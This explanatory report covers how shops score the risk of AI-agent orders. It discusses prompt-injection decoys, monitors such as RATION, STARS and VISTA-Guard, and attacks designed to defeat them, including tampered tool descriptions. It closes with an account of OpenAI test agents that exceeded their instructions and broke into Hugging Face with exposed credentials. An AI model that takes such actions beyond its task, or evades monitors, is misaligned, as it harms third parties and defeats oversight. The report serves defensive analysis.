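That could still be useful to a shop. An assistant that obeys a harmless hidden instruction might also obey instructions planted in a review, so the shop could ask the customer to confirm the assistant's orders. But the shop would be running prompt injections on its own customers' assistants, and it should keep them harmless. One of the systems from 2024 has a mode that leads an attacking agent to compromise its owner's machine, which *Say Shibboleth* classes as a form of hacking back. If a shop used that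 mode on its website, the compromised machine might belong to a customer.

### When an honest agent takes the bait

The use of decoys assumes that honest visitors leave them alone, but in one of Ghifiardi's trials a legitimate agent did not. He had given it the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the debugging page, found the fake key and used it instead of the real one. The server cut it off along with the attackers.

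Hidden links carry a similar risk. Kang and colleagues point out that an agent that reads a page's code may find content that people can't see. It could follow a hidden link with no sign that the link was meant to be invisible. An agent that works from screenshots, honest or not, would probably never find the link. The decoy would then separate agents by how they read pages, which has little to do with the harm they might do.

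Rassul and Rashid may have avoided false alarms partly because their fake tools had blatant names. An agent shopping for shoes doesn't need a tool that sends data to an attacker's server. A spare key looks much more useful, and agents often try another route when the first one fails, so a shop that makes its bait more tempting will probably catch more honest agents too.

Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a decoy as strong but inconclusive evidence, and choosing a limited response that is easy to reverse. His server blocked only the client that had used the fake key, for 15 minutes. If that client were an honest assistant, its order would be late but the account would stay open.

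## How are the signals combined into a score and a decision?

Suppose the order for shoes comes from a data centre, its TLS handshake doesn't match the browser named in its headers, and the delivery address is new to the account. Each of these often has an innocent explanation. The shop has to estimate how likely the order is to be harmful given all three, and then choose a response.

### Multiplying the evidence

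The usual method is Bayes' rule. The shop starts with the prior odds, the ratio of harmful to harmless orders before it considers any evidence. It then multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio for each signal:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3 …

ratio = P(signal | harmful order) ÷ P(signal | harmless order)

If 30% of harmful orders and 10% of harmless ones come from data centres, the ratio for a data-centre address is 3. A ratio above 1 raises the risk, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. Suppose that one order in 1,000 is harmful, and that the three signals have ratios of 3, 5 and 8:

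| Evidence added | Ratio | Odds that the order is harmful | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| Data-centre address | 3 | 3 to 999 | 0.3% |
| Mismatched handshake | 5 | 15 to 999 | 1.5% |
| New delivery address | 8 | 120 to 999 | 10.7% |

The last figure is 120 ÷ (120 + 999). The three signals raise the risk about a hundredfold, but almost nine in ten such orders are still harmless. Some systems add points instead of multiplying ratios, which gives the same result if the points are the logarithms of the ratios.

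The ratios change over time. As more customers use cloud assistants, the share of harmless orders from data centres might rise from 10% to 30%. The ratio for that signal would then fall from 3 down to 1, and a shop that kept using the old ratio would overstate the odds threefold.

### Signals with a common cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent among harmful orders and also among harmless ones. The first two signals in the example may not be independent, because a single automation tool running in a data centre with its own networking software could produce both. If mismatched handshakes only come from data centres, the address adds no information once the shop knows about the handshake. Counting the pair once, with a ratio of 5, gives odds of 40 to 999 and a probability of about 3.8%.

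The shop could instead measure how often the two signals occur together in past orders. But ten yes-or-no signals have 1,024 possible combinations, and most shops have too few confirmed cases of harm to estimate the risk of each one. A common compromise is logistic regression, which learns a weight for each signal from labelled examples and can give overlapping signals less weight.

Double counting can also happen within a session. If an agent sends seven requests from the same data centre and the shop multiplies the odds by 3 each time, the estimated risk climbs from 0.1% to 69%, although the shop has learned only one fact.

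A valid signature can change what the other signals mean. If it shows that the order comes from a cloud assistant that always uses this network and browser, the IP address and handshake are no longer suspicious, and their ratios fall to about 1. The new delivery address still multiplies the odds of harm by 8. If one in 1,000 of the assistant's orders is harmful, the odds for this order are therefore 8 to 999, or a probability of about 0.8%.

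### From a probability to a response

The best response also depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Suppose a harmful order costs the shop £100 and a harmless one earns it £30. If the shop asks for confirmation on the customer's phone, one honest customer in five gives up, and one harmful order in ten still gets through. With p as the probability of harm, the expected losses are:

- Allow: p × £100
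- Step-up check: (1 − p) × 20% × £30 + p × 10% × £100
- Refuse: (1 − p) × £30

At 10.7%, allowing the order costs £10.72 on average, a step-up check £6.43 and refusal £26.78, so the shop should ask for confirmation. At 3.8%, allowing the order costs £3.85 and the check £6.15, so the shop should allow it. Counting the data-centre address and the handshake separately would have led to the wrong decision.

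If the message on the phone leaves out the delivery address, customers might approve 80% of orders from hijacked agents, the same share as for genuine orders. At a 10.7% probability that the agent is hijacked, the check would then cost £13.94, more than allowing the order unchecked.

The same formulas give different thresholds for different actions:

| Action | Loss if harmful | Profit if harmless | Step-up check above | Refuse above |
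|---|---|---|---|---|
| View a product page | £0.01 | £0.30 | 87% | 99.6% |
| Order shoes | £100 | £30 | 6.3% | 71% |
| Buy a £100 gift card | £100 | £3 | 0.7% | 19% |

A shop that applied one threshold to every request would either block harmless visitors who are only browsing or accept far too much risk on gift cards.

### Comparing a login with the customer's history

Websites used this kind of score before AI agents arrived. Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, published what they describe as the first public evaluation of such a system for logins, using data from LinkedIn. They assume that the password is correct and ask whether the person using it is the account's owner. Their score is:

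score = product over all features of [P(attack | value) × P(value) ÷ P(value | user, legitimate)] × P(user | attack) ÷ P(user | legitimate)

A feature is an attribute such as the source address or browser name, and its value is what the server received this time. The first term in the brackets is the value's reputation, such as how often an address is involved in abuse. The other two terms compare how common the value is across all logins to the site with how common it is in this user's logins. If a browser accounts for 2% of all logins but 80% of the user's, their ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.8 = 0.025, which greatly lowers the score. The final fraction compares how often attackers target the user's account with how often the user logs in.

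The formula is another form of the likelihood ratio. Few sites have recorded enough attacks to estimate how often attackers use each address, so Freeman and colleagues use Bayes' rule to replace that estimate with the address's reputation, which a site can buy from a specialist. This substitution would also help a shop that has seen few attacks through AI agents.

When a value is new to a user, its share of her past logins is zero, so the formula would divide by zero. Freeman and colleagues avoid this by reserving some probability for unseen values. If a user has logged in once from each of nine addresses and the system allows for three unseen ones, each address, old or new, gets a probability of 1/12. They also group addresses by internet provider and country, so a new address at her usual provider raises the score less than one in a new country. A shop could similarly group all the addresses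 of a signed cloud assistant, so that a visit from a different machine still looks familiar.

The test used only the source address and the browser name, with six months of login history. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate logins, the system caught the following shares of account takeovers:

| Evidence | Takeovers caught |
|---|---|
| Source address | 44% |
| Browser name | 47% |
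| Both, multiplied | 75% |
| Both, with learned weights | 89% |

Most of those takeovers were attempts by one botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Among accounts that attackers had actually got into, the system caught 77%. These attackers were probably better than average, because LinkedIn's existing defences had failed to stop them. A simple rule that flagged any login from a new country would have caught only 6.7% of them, though it would also have flagged fewer legitimate logins (3.7%).

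Like the shop in the worked example, Freeman and colleagues use two thresholds. The system accepts a login if its score is below the lower threshold, rejects it if the score is above the higher one, and asks for more proof if the score is in between. They also assume that an attacker doesn't adapt their address and browser to each victim. This assumption does not hold for a hijacked agent, which already uses the customer's normal setup without any effort by the attacker.

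### Why a self-report should never lower the score

An agent might add the words "the user approved this" to its order. Suppose that at first 20% of harmful agents do this and 60% of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is 20 ÷ 60, or one third, so the shop cuts the odds that an agent is harmful by two thirds when its order includes the words. But attackers can easily add them, and once they learn that the words lower the odds, they all will. The ratio then becomes 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, so the words now raise the odds. Even if every harmless agent used the words too, the ratio would only fall to 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

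The same argument applies to any statement that a caller can make without effort. If attackers always make it, its likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the share of harmless callers who make it, which can never be less than 1. The shop should therefore, from the start, let an unverified self-report raise the score but never lower it. Penalising agents that omit the statement would have the same effect as lowering the score of agents that make it.

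An incriminating self-report can raise the risk score because an attacker has no reason to make a false one. Some attackers give themselves away through carelessness. In one of Freeman and colleagues' simulated attacks, the attacker left the name of a Python program in the User-Agent field, and the system caught 99% of these logins while wrongly flagging 1% of legitimate ones. When simulated attackers picked browser names at random from real logins, checking the browser name alone caught fewer than 0.2% of the attack logins, even when 10% of legitimate logins were flagged.

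Freeman and colleagues' own formula breaks the rule, since it lowers the score when the browser name matches the customer's usual one. An attacker first has to learn which browser she uses, but a phishing site can record it when she types in her password. Detection fell to 74% against simulated attackers who copied the browser name and used an IP address in the victim's country, and to 19% when the formula also lacked reputation data for addresses and browsers. A stricter version would raise the score for an unfamiliar browser name but not lower it for a familiar one.

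An agent shouldn't estimate the possible loss from its own actions. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a design for companies that run many agents, in which a trusted system calculates that loss for each action. An agent can propose an irreversible transfer, but it can't label it refundable. If the system can't identify an action, it assumes the matching type with the largest possible loss.

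This rule makes the shop lose some orders from honest agents. Of every 1,000 orders that score 10.7%, about 893 are harmless. Their agents may all state truthfully that the customer approved, but the shop still asks each customer to confirm, and it loses about 179 of these harmless orders because customers give up. If the shop also raises the score whenever a caller says it is an AI agent, operators will have a reason to present their agents as ordinary browsers. Being an agent doesn't suggest harm, so the shop should raise the score only for statements that do.

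An honest agent can lower its score by giving the shop something to verify. In the example, 80% of honest customers complete the phone confirmation, but only 10% of harmful orders pass it. A completed confirmation therefore has a ratio of 1/8 and cuts the risk from 10.7% to 1.5%.

### NIST's trust algorithm

A company that receives requests from its own agents has more information for judging them. *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide from the American standards agency NIST, describes how an organisation can judge each request without trusting it just because it comes from inside the network. Its "trust algorithm" takes in the request, records about the person or program making it, the state of the requester's device, the requirements for accessing the resource, and reports of current threats.

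NIST distinguishes two ways of combining these inputs. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition. A score-based algorithm computes a confidence level from weighted data sources and compares it with a threshold for that resource. If the score is too low, the system can refuse the request or reduce the caller's permissions, for example by letting it read a file but not change it.

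With a pure score, good results on some inputs can offset a serious failure on another. A familiar network and a long history shouldn't compensate for an expired login token. Fixed criteria avoid this problem, and the shop can combine them with a score by checking the signature, token and permissions first, then scoring only the requests that pass.

The guide also distinguishes algorithms that evaluate each request alone from those that consider the caller's recent history. It gives the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. If the account suddenly opens more than 100, a history-based algorithm can raise an alert, while one that evaluates each request alone may not. NIST prefers history-based algorithms but accepts that not every organisation has the systems to support them.

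NIST doesn't specify the weights or thresholds, and it expects organisations to adjust them after refusing some legitimate requests. It also warns that an organisation has much less control over the public's devices than over its own, so a shop has to do without most of the device data.

### Running totals and hard limits

Actions that are acceptable individually can add up to an unacceptable loss. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulate a company with fifty purchasing agents, each of which may place orders of up to $50,000. The company can tolerate $250,000 of exposure to unrecoverable losses in a trading day. When a price alert gives all fifty agents a reason to buy at once, checks on individual orders approve every purchase, and the average exposure is 2.4 times the limit. With a thousand agents, it is 48 times.

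The system keeps a running balance. Before each purchase, it reserves 52% of the price, a cautious estimate of the part that can't be recovered, and refuses the purchase if the total would exceed the limit. The company stayed within its limit in all 300 simulated runs. By contrast, a system that stopped the agents only after recorded losses reached the limit ended at 2.2 times the limit when losses took fifty time steps to appear.

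The balance lost business because it let through only 14% of the purchases in the rush. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that real losses can exceed the limit if the system prices actions wrongly or if many purchases go bad for the same reason.

A shop could keep a simpler total, such as the value of goods sent to unconfirmed addresses. Four £90 orders would each fall under a £100 order limit, but a £200 limit on the daily total would stop the third. The shop should track this total by account, because an attacker can reset a session's total by starting a new session. A second total for each delivery address would catch an attacker who spreads orders over many accounts.

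Some actions also need a fixed limit that applies however good the score is. Unlike a parcel that is still in the warehouse, a gift-card code can't be recovered once someone has spent it. A limit of £100 in gift cards per day without phone confirmation caps the loss even if the score is badly wrong. The shop can also hold orders overnight after an address change and email the customer, which gives her time to cancel an action that would otherwise be irreversible.

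### Scores that companies can buy

Many companies buy a ready-made score. Cloudflare's *Bot scores* describes a number from 1 to 99, where 1 means the request almost certainly came from a program and 99 means it almost certainly came from a person. A request that matches a known automation fingerprint usually gets a 1. A machine-learning model produces most of the other scores from headers, browser signals and the pattern of the session. Cloudflare also uses a cookie to smooth a visitor's score over many requests, which reduces false alarms.

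The model estimates the probability that the client is human. Cloudflare gives the example of predicting whether the client would pass one of its challenges. Several web agents in Fayolle and colleagues' study passed Cloudflare's Turnstile test, so a capable agent might well receive a score fairly typical of a human. Because the model estimates whether the client is human, a score of 1 for the shoe order wouldn't mean a 99% chance of fraud.

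The shop can still use Cloudflare's score as one signal. Cloudflare classes scores below 30 as automated or likely automated. The shop could measure how often these scores occur in harmful orders and in harmless ones, then divide the first rate by the second to get a likelihood ratio. It should avoid counting the browser signals again, since Cloudflare's model has already used them. A score of 0 needs separate handling because it means Cloudflare didn't evaluate the request.

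Microsoft's Entra, which manages identities and logins for companies, measures something closer to harm. Microsoft says Entra learns an agent's normal activity and flags departures from it, such as an attempt to reach an unfamiliar resource. Its documentation lists all of these detections as "offline", meaning they arrive after the event, so they can't stop the first suspicious request. But a company can set rules that check an agent's risk before granting it further access.

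The report of risky agents covers only identities registered with Entra's agent platform, so this approach suits a company's own agents better than unknown agents visiting a shop. For user logins, Entra also lets administrators either mark a login as safe, so that the system treats similar logins as safe in future, or dismiss a risk that was real but harmless on this occasion, such as a planned security test. A shop could likewise dismiss the alert on a gift order that the customer confirms, while still checking the next new address.

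F5, which sells security for websites and APIs, announced a risk score for devices in September 2026. Help Net Security's *F5 Bot Defense uses real-time risk scoring to detect fraud and abuse* reports that F5 checks for signs of tampering and tracks a device across sessions and accounts. Customers can use the score to allow a request, rate-limit it, require a step-up check or block it. The announcement gives no accuracy figures. Recognising a device across accounts could expose one thief using fifty stolen logins, but cloud assistants may be hard to tell apart because many customers' agents run on nearly identical machines. F5 also sorts traffic into humans, trusted AI agents and malicious bots, but a hijacked agent from a trusted operator doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups.

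### RATION and the data a server lacks

*RATION*, the framework that monitors tool calls from the agent's side, keeps a separate limit for each measurement instead of combining them into one score. It blocks any call that breaks a limit in the user's request, such as a maximum of $200 per transfer, or that uses a tool agents haven't used before for the same type of task.

Other limits are softer. For each type of task, RATION uses past runs to set limits on the total number of tool calls, the number that change something or contact an outside party, and the amount of text the model processes. Each limit is set at the 95th percentile, so about one normal run in twenty exceeds it. Because these false alarms are expected, the monitor only holds the call and asks the agent to reconsider, then raises the limit by half. A shop that sets its limits this way should also respond mildly when a session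 exceeds one.

On DTap, the hardest of its four benchmarks, RATION reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 38.7% to 16.5%. Agents under attack completed 69.1% of their tasks with RATION, up from 65.7%, and agents that weren't under attack did about as well as they did without it. Another defence, which restricts the tools an agent can use, reduced the attack success rate to 11.2%, but agents under attack then completed only 27.3% of their tasks. On the other three benchmarks, where the researchers used the older GPT-4.1, attacks on agents with RATION succeeded at most 1.4% of the time.

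Attacks that the researchers designed specifically to defeat RATION raised the success rate in DTap's telecoms tasks from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. All the successes from the two automated methods involved changing the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. When the researchers restored the original descriptions before each run, the rate fell to 1.2%.

A shop couldn't run the same system on its own server, because it lacks most of the inputs:

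| What RATION uses | What the shop has |
|---|---|
| The user's original request | Nothing, unless a signed mandate or a confirmation contains part of it |
| Every tool call the agent proposes | Only the calls that reach the shop |
| The amount of text the model has processed | Nothing |
| Past runs of similar tasks | Past visits, usually without the task behind them |

The limits taken from the user's request had the largest effect. In the telecoms tasks, they cut the rate of successful attacks from 42.3% to 14.7%. Adding the list of usual tools cut it to 6.4%, and adding the limits on total activity didn't reduce it further. On the AgentDyn benchmark, the request-based limits cut the rate from 53.7% to 9.1%, and the other two measures together cut it to 1.4%. The researchers didn't test the activity limits alone, so we can't tell from these results how well a shop would do with only those.

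Activity limits look more useful when an agent gets into trouble by itself. In twelve web tasks, the researchers made the requested page return a "not found" error. Without a defence, the agent did something unsafe in 83.3% of runs, mostly guessing addresses the user hadn't asked it to visit. With RATION, it did nothing unsafe in any run. A shop can count failed guesses at its own addresses without knowing the user's request, and slow the agent after the first few.

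## How accurate are such scores, and what do mistakes cost?

Suppose the shop receives 1,000,000 requests in a day and 100 of them are harmful. Its detector has a true-positive rate of 99%, so it flags 99 of the 100. Its false-positive rate is 1%, so it wrongly flags one in a hundred harmless requests. That sounds accurate, but nearly all its alarms are false:

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
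|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, just under 1%, are right. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. An alarm from this detector has a likelihood ratio of 99% ÷ 1% = 99, which turns prior odds of 1 to 9,999 into 99 to 9,999.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that looks for break-ins. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignore how rare break-ins are. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day, about 20 of them caused by intruders. Even if a detector caught all 20, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At that same rate, a detector that caught only 70% of them would be right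 in 58% of its alarms. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be right, even if the detector caught all 20.

The same applies to the shop. Raising its detection rate from 99% to 100% would add one correct alarm a day. Cutting its false-positive rate to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false alarms a day, and 9% of the remaining alarms would be correct.

Axelsson expected that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would start ignoring all of them. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. One solution is to set a separate threshold for each action. In this example, an alarm means a risk of about 1%, which is too low to justify a phone confirmation for the shoes but high enough to justify one for a £100 gift card.

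The shop can also focus on types of orders that are more often harmful. If one gift-card order in 100 is harmful, half of this detector's alarms on those orders will be correct.

### Agents are much more common than attacks

At the same error rates, a far larger share of alarms is correct when the task is to recognise AI agents. Wang and colleagues cite a Cloudflare figure that AI bots, a category that includes crawlers, made up 8.7% of web-page traffic in 2025. In a million requests, the detector would raise 86,130 correct alarms and 9,130 false ones, so about 90% would be correct. A good result at recognising agents is therefore weak evidence of how well a shop could find the few harmful requests.

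Fingerprinting studies measure how well classifiers recognise agents. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to label sessions as human, bot or agent. The human sessions came from a public collection of people solving CAPTCHAs. The researchers generated 5,000 bot sessions from statistical distributions and recorded 1,025 agent sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright. The classifiers identified the agents perfectly in all 30 training runs.

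The agents performed tasks such as filling in a form, reading Wikipedia and choosing from a menu. No session was labeled for harm. Choudhary and colleagues also tested four detectors that could classify visitors only as human or bot, and one of them classified all 1,025 agents as bots. That counts as a score of 100% for agent detection, but a shop that used this detector to refuse bots would have wrongly refused all 1,025 agents.

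A detector can also catch 100% of agents without learning to distinguish them from other users. One classifier tested by Choudhary and colleagues, which used only a measure of how straight the pointer moved, did this by labelling every session an agent. Only 33% of its alarms were right, because agents made up a third of the data. The researchers report this failure and exclude the classifier from their recommendations.

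Wang and colleagues' scores fell on an unseen task, which suggests that even for recognising agents, a result from one website may not hold on another.

### What did "100%" count?

Fingerprint's claim of "100% certainty" for authorised agents needs the same scrutiny. On its *AI Agent Detection* page, the company now applies that figure only to signed agents, such as ChatGPT, and gives no percentage for unsigned ones, such as Muse and Grok Bot.

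The 100% claim is plausible but almost true by definition, because Fingerprint counts only agents with a valid signature. If an agent stops signing, it is no longer counted, and the figure stays at 100%. The figure doesn't measure what share of all agents Fingerprint finds, how many people it mistakes for agents, or how many harmful orders it flags, which a shop would also want to know.

According to its documentation, Fingerprint has to recognise unsigned agents from browser signals rather than verify them cryptographically. Some of the company's marketing is less careful, such as the heading "Cryptographically verify every AI agent" on its *Automation and Bot Detection* page.

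### STARS: scoring an agent's next action

Two systems published in 2026 do try to measure harm, though both run on the agent's side. In *STARS*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) score each call an agent is about to make to a skill, an add-on for tasks such as running code or sending messages. Their test data, SIA-Bench, contains 3,000 proposed calls, each labelled allow, escalate (ask for confirmation or a second review) or block. They built it by using templates and a language model to expand a smaller set of cases. They kept 450 cases of prompt injection out of training to test the system on an unfamiliar attack.

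The main measure is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of alarms that are correct as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of high-risk calls in the data, so a useful system must score higher than that.

| Test data | No scoring | STARS | High-risk calls in the top-scoring 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
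| Familiar kinds of attack | 0.169 | 0.204 | 20.0% |
| Unfamiliar prompt injection | 0.364 | 0.439 | 55.6% |

In both tests, STARS's AUPRC is about a fifth higher than with no scoring. It seems to do much better on the unfamiliar attacks mostly because more of those calls were high-risk to begin with. STARS helps more when a reviewer has time to check only the top-scoring tenth of calls. Of the 45 prompt-injection calls in that group, 25 were high-risk, compared with about 16 in a random selection of the same size.

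Zhang and colleagues also turned the score into decisions, using two sets of thresholds. On prompt injection, the lenient set blocked no harmless calls but caught only 15.7% of the dangerous ones. The strict set caught 51.9%, but it blocked 33.8% of the harmless calls, and the share of tasks that agents could complete fell from 88.9% to 51.3%.

A shop would lack most of the information behind the STARS score. In the published settings, the part that judges a call in context gives 39% of the weight to the agent's earlier actions, 30% to the trustworthiness of earlier tool results, 15% to the flow of untrusted data into the call, 10% to the user's request, and 5% to the call's own arguments. The shop receives the arguments and can record earlier calls to its own server. It also knows what its own tools can do, which STARS scores separately.

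### VISTA-Guard: 84.2 on familiar data, 56.9 on unfamiliar data

*Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents VISTA-Guard, which protects an agent from a tool that behaves normally while the agent tries it out, but does harm when the final call has a particular combination of settings. The agent first makes three test calls. VISTA-Guard then summarises any warnings and inconsistencies in the results, adds the details of the proposed final call, and has a specially trained language model decide whether to allow the call.

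The main test uses 1,970 constructed episodes, in which the researchers paired dangerous calls with safe versions of the same task. Their measure penalises both kinds of mistake:

GuardedJoint = 100 − 2 × (% of dangerous calls accepted) − 1.5 × (% of safe calls refused)

If the result is negative, the score is 0. The second row below comes from 9,216 episodes based on two other test sets, with tool types absent from training. The last row uses the main data with everything removed except the details of the final call.

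| Test | Dangerous calls accepted | Safe calls refused | GuardedJoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data, best model | 4.2% | 5.0% | 84.2 |
| Unfamiliar tools | 2.4% | 25.5% | 56.9 |
| Final call only, another model | 4.5% | 89.0% | 0 |

VISTA-Guard's score fell from 84.2 to 56.9 on the unfamiliar tools entirely because it refused safe calls. It refused a quarter of them, although it also accepted slightly fewer dangerous calls. The 84.2 is an average of five tests whose scores ranged from 60.8 to 100.

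A shop couldn't use VISTA-Guard as it stands, because it is designed to assess risk from the remote server. The last row is closest to the shop's position, since the shop receives the call but not the agent's experience with other tools. With only the final call, Llama-3.1-8B refused 89% of safe calls. With all the data, it scored 62.6. A shop could replace some of the missing information with the account's history, but Yan and colleagues didn't test that.

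Neither AUPRC on these test sets nor GuardedJoint reflects how rare harm is in a real shop. If one order in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates carried over, nearly all the alarms would be false:

| System | Dangerous calls caught | Safe calls blocked | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARS, strict thresholds, prompt injection | 51.9% | 33.8% | At most 0.15% |
| VISTA-Guard, familiar data | 95.8% | 5.0% | 1.9% |
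| VISTA-Guard, unfamiliar tools | 97.6% | 25.5% | 0.4% |

Without a detector, a randomly chosen order would have a 0.1% chance of being harmful, so an alarm from STARS would add very little information.

### New devices, adaptive attackers and live traffic

Detectors of agents are also less accurate on unfamiliar devices. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Wang and colleagues' browser data using ROC-AUC, the chance that a random agent session scores higher than a random human one (guessing would get 0.5). Their classifier scored 0.980 when it had been trained on other browsers on the same devices, but 0.618 when the devices were new to it. The agents in that data had used only seven devices, so the classifier had probably learned to recognise them.

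Nilforushan and colleagues also tested an agent that disguised both its browser and its behaviour. Their combined detector flagged 150 of 172 sessions overall, but none of that agent's 12 sessions.

That experiment measured whether a detector could recognise an agent. The closest equivalent for harm comes from RATION's developers, who designed attacks to defeat their own monitor, which runs on the agent's side. No one seems to have published a test of a server-side harm score against attackers who adapt to it, or one on live traffic from AI agents. Freeman and colleagues did use real LinkedIn logins, but that was in 2016. A live test would also be hard to grade, because a shop that refuses an order rarely finds out whether it was harmful.

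### Who gets refused by mistake?

Detectors sometimes flag people who are not using an agent. Nilforushan and colleagues' combined detector wrongly flagged four of 155 human sessions (2.58%) kept out of training. In a stricter test with unfamiliar devices and agents, the false-positive rate was between 3.2% and 7.9%. At those rates, a shop with 100,000 human visitors a day would wrongly flag roughly 2,600 to 7,900.

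Customers who do use agents may fare worse. Fingerprint gives unsigned agents such as Muse a "bad" verdict because they haven't proved who they are. It says in its documentation that the verdict doesn't mean they are malicious, and advises shops to look at the more detailed results when setting rules for particular agents. Yet the sample checkout code on its *AI Agent Detection* page refuses every visitor with a "bad" verdict. A shop that copied the code would turn away a customer who had asked Muse to buy shoes.

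A customer may not know that a shop no longer accepts her agent. According to Fingerprint's *Ai agents Articles* (2026), Grok Bot stopped identifying itself in October 2026. A shop that admits only agents that identify themselves would then have started refusing requests from Grok Bot, even though its users had done nothing different.

Mistakes also affect some groups more than others. A privacy-conscious customer may connect through a VPN, whose addresses often belong to data centres, or use a browser that hides or randomises its features. Detectors tend to treat rare values as suspicious. One of Nilforushan and colleagues' models flagged all 12 sessions from a modified browser because none of its human examples had the same graphics and audio readings. The researchers caution that real people's devices might produce those readings too.

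Mobile networks, universities and offices often put many people behind one IP address, so one person's abuse can raise the risk score of everyone else who uses it. A strict limit on requests per address could block a whole student residence when a sale opens.

People who use assistive technology can look like agents. Someone who shops with a screen reader may press a button without moving a pointer, and dictation software may insert a whole sentence at once. Choudhary and colleagues detected agents with a classifier that relied largely on the absence of the pointer and scroll-wheel events that physical devices produce. Their human examples all came from people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, so the study doesn't measure how often the classifier would mistake a keyboard user for an agent.

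A refusal leaves these customers with no way to complete the order, while a step-up check lets them continue if they can use it. A visual puzzle would exclude many blind customers, so the shop should offer other methods, such as a code by text message or a phone call. The shop can also record how often each group of browsers and networks fails the check, to find some of these problems without asking anyone about a disability.

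### The privacy cost

Fingerprinting takes some privacy from every visitor, including the 999,900 in the opening example whose requests are harmless. Fingerprint (2026) combines more than 100 signals for each visitor. TechIntelPro's *Fingerprint Enhances Fraud Detection with New Smart Signals* reports that the company turns them into a "stable and persistent" visitor ID. The ID can link a thief's accounts, but it also lets the shop recognise a customer who has cleared her cookies or logged out to avoid being identified.

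Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive requires a website to get consent before it reads information from a visitor's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the visitor has requested. A shop can argue that a fraud check at checkout is strictly necessary, but the argument is weaker for a script that fingerprints everyone who looks at a product page.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies if the data can single out a person. It recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but permits using only as much data as that purpose requires. It restricts decisions made entirely by software if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Refusing to sell a pair of shoes probably doesn't have such an effect, but freezing a bank account might.

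The shop may be able to collect less data without losing much accuracy. Choudhary and colleagues' classifier still found every agent after they removed 15 of its 17 behavioural measures, and it improved slightly when they removed the first eight. On unfamiliar devices, Nilforushan and colleagues' detailed browser features scored a ROC-AUC of only 0.540, close to chance. Checking whether the browser's details agreed with the rest of the connection scored 0.774. The shop can run that check when a request arrives and keep only the result, without storing a fingerprint.

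## What did the targeted servers see in the incidents of 2026?

The closest evidence to a live test of a harm score comes from organisations that described what happened when agents reached their systems in 2026. Two of the cases below are break-ins, and in the other two, companies turned away assistants that their own customers had sent. These accounts are less informative than an experiment would be, because each organisation chose what to disclose and none released a risk score for the requests it received.

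### Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report says that the company was testing the models' hacking skills in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet, and that the agents attacked Hugging Face to try to solve the test. OpenAI hadn't intended the attack, so this is a case of agents exceeding their instructions.

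The agents looked more like thieves to Hugging Face because they used real users' credentials, which they had found exposed on the public internet. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He reached that view after studying the attack, and it wouldn't have justified leaving the agent alone while it was inside Hugging Face's systems.

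Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports more than 17,000 events in the attacker's log. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT firm noze, gives a later count of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Of these, 7,677 took place on 11 July, or one every 11 seconds on average.

Hugging Face couldn't see all of this at the time. It reconstructed the attack largely from the agent's logs, which it retrieved from an outside machine while stopping the intrusion and then matched with its own records. About 4,900 of the actions came before 11 July, some of them on other companies' machines.

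According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, including the system that gathers security logs from across the company. But the alerts didn't become more urgent as they accumulated, and nobody connected them in time. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and credits the correlation of those alerts with exposing the break-in. The two accounts are compatible if the correlation worked but came late. The agent's last recorded action was on the afternoon of 13 July, about two and a half days after it got inside. The security team had already cut its network access by then.

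Hugging Face then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

By 16 July the company could tell that an agent was responsible. It described an autonomous framework, apparently based on software for security research, that carried out thousands of actions from many short-lived environments. But it didn't know who ran the agent or which model it used. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one without restrictions. In fact, most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

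OpenAI was slower to notice, as the dates in the two companies' accounts show:

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Cuts off the agent's network access | Unaware of the break-in |
| 16 July | Discloses the attack without naming an operator | |
| 17 July | Receives a query from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 July | | Gets an alert about unusual activity on its internal systems, with no known link to Hugging Face |
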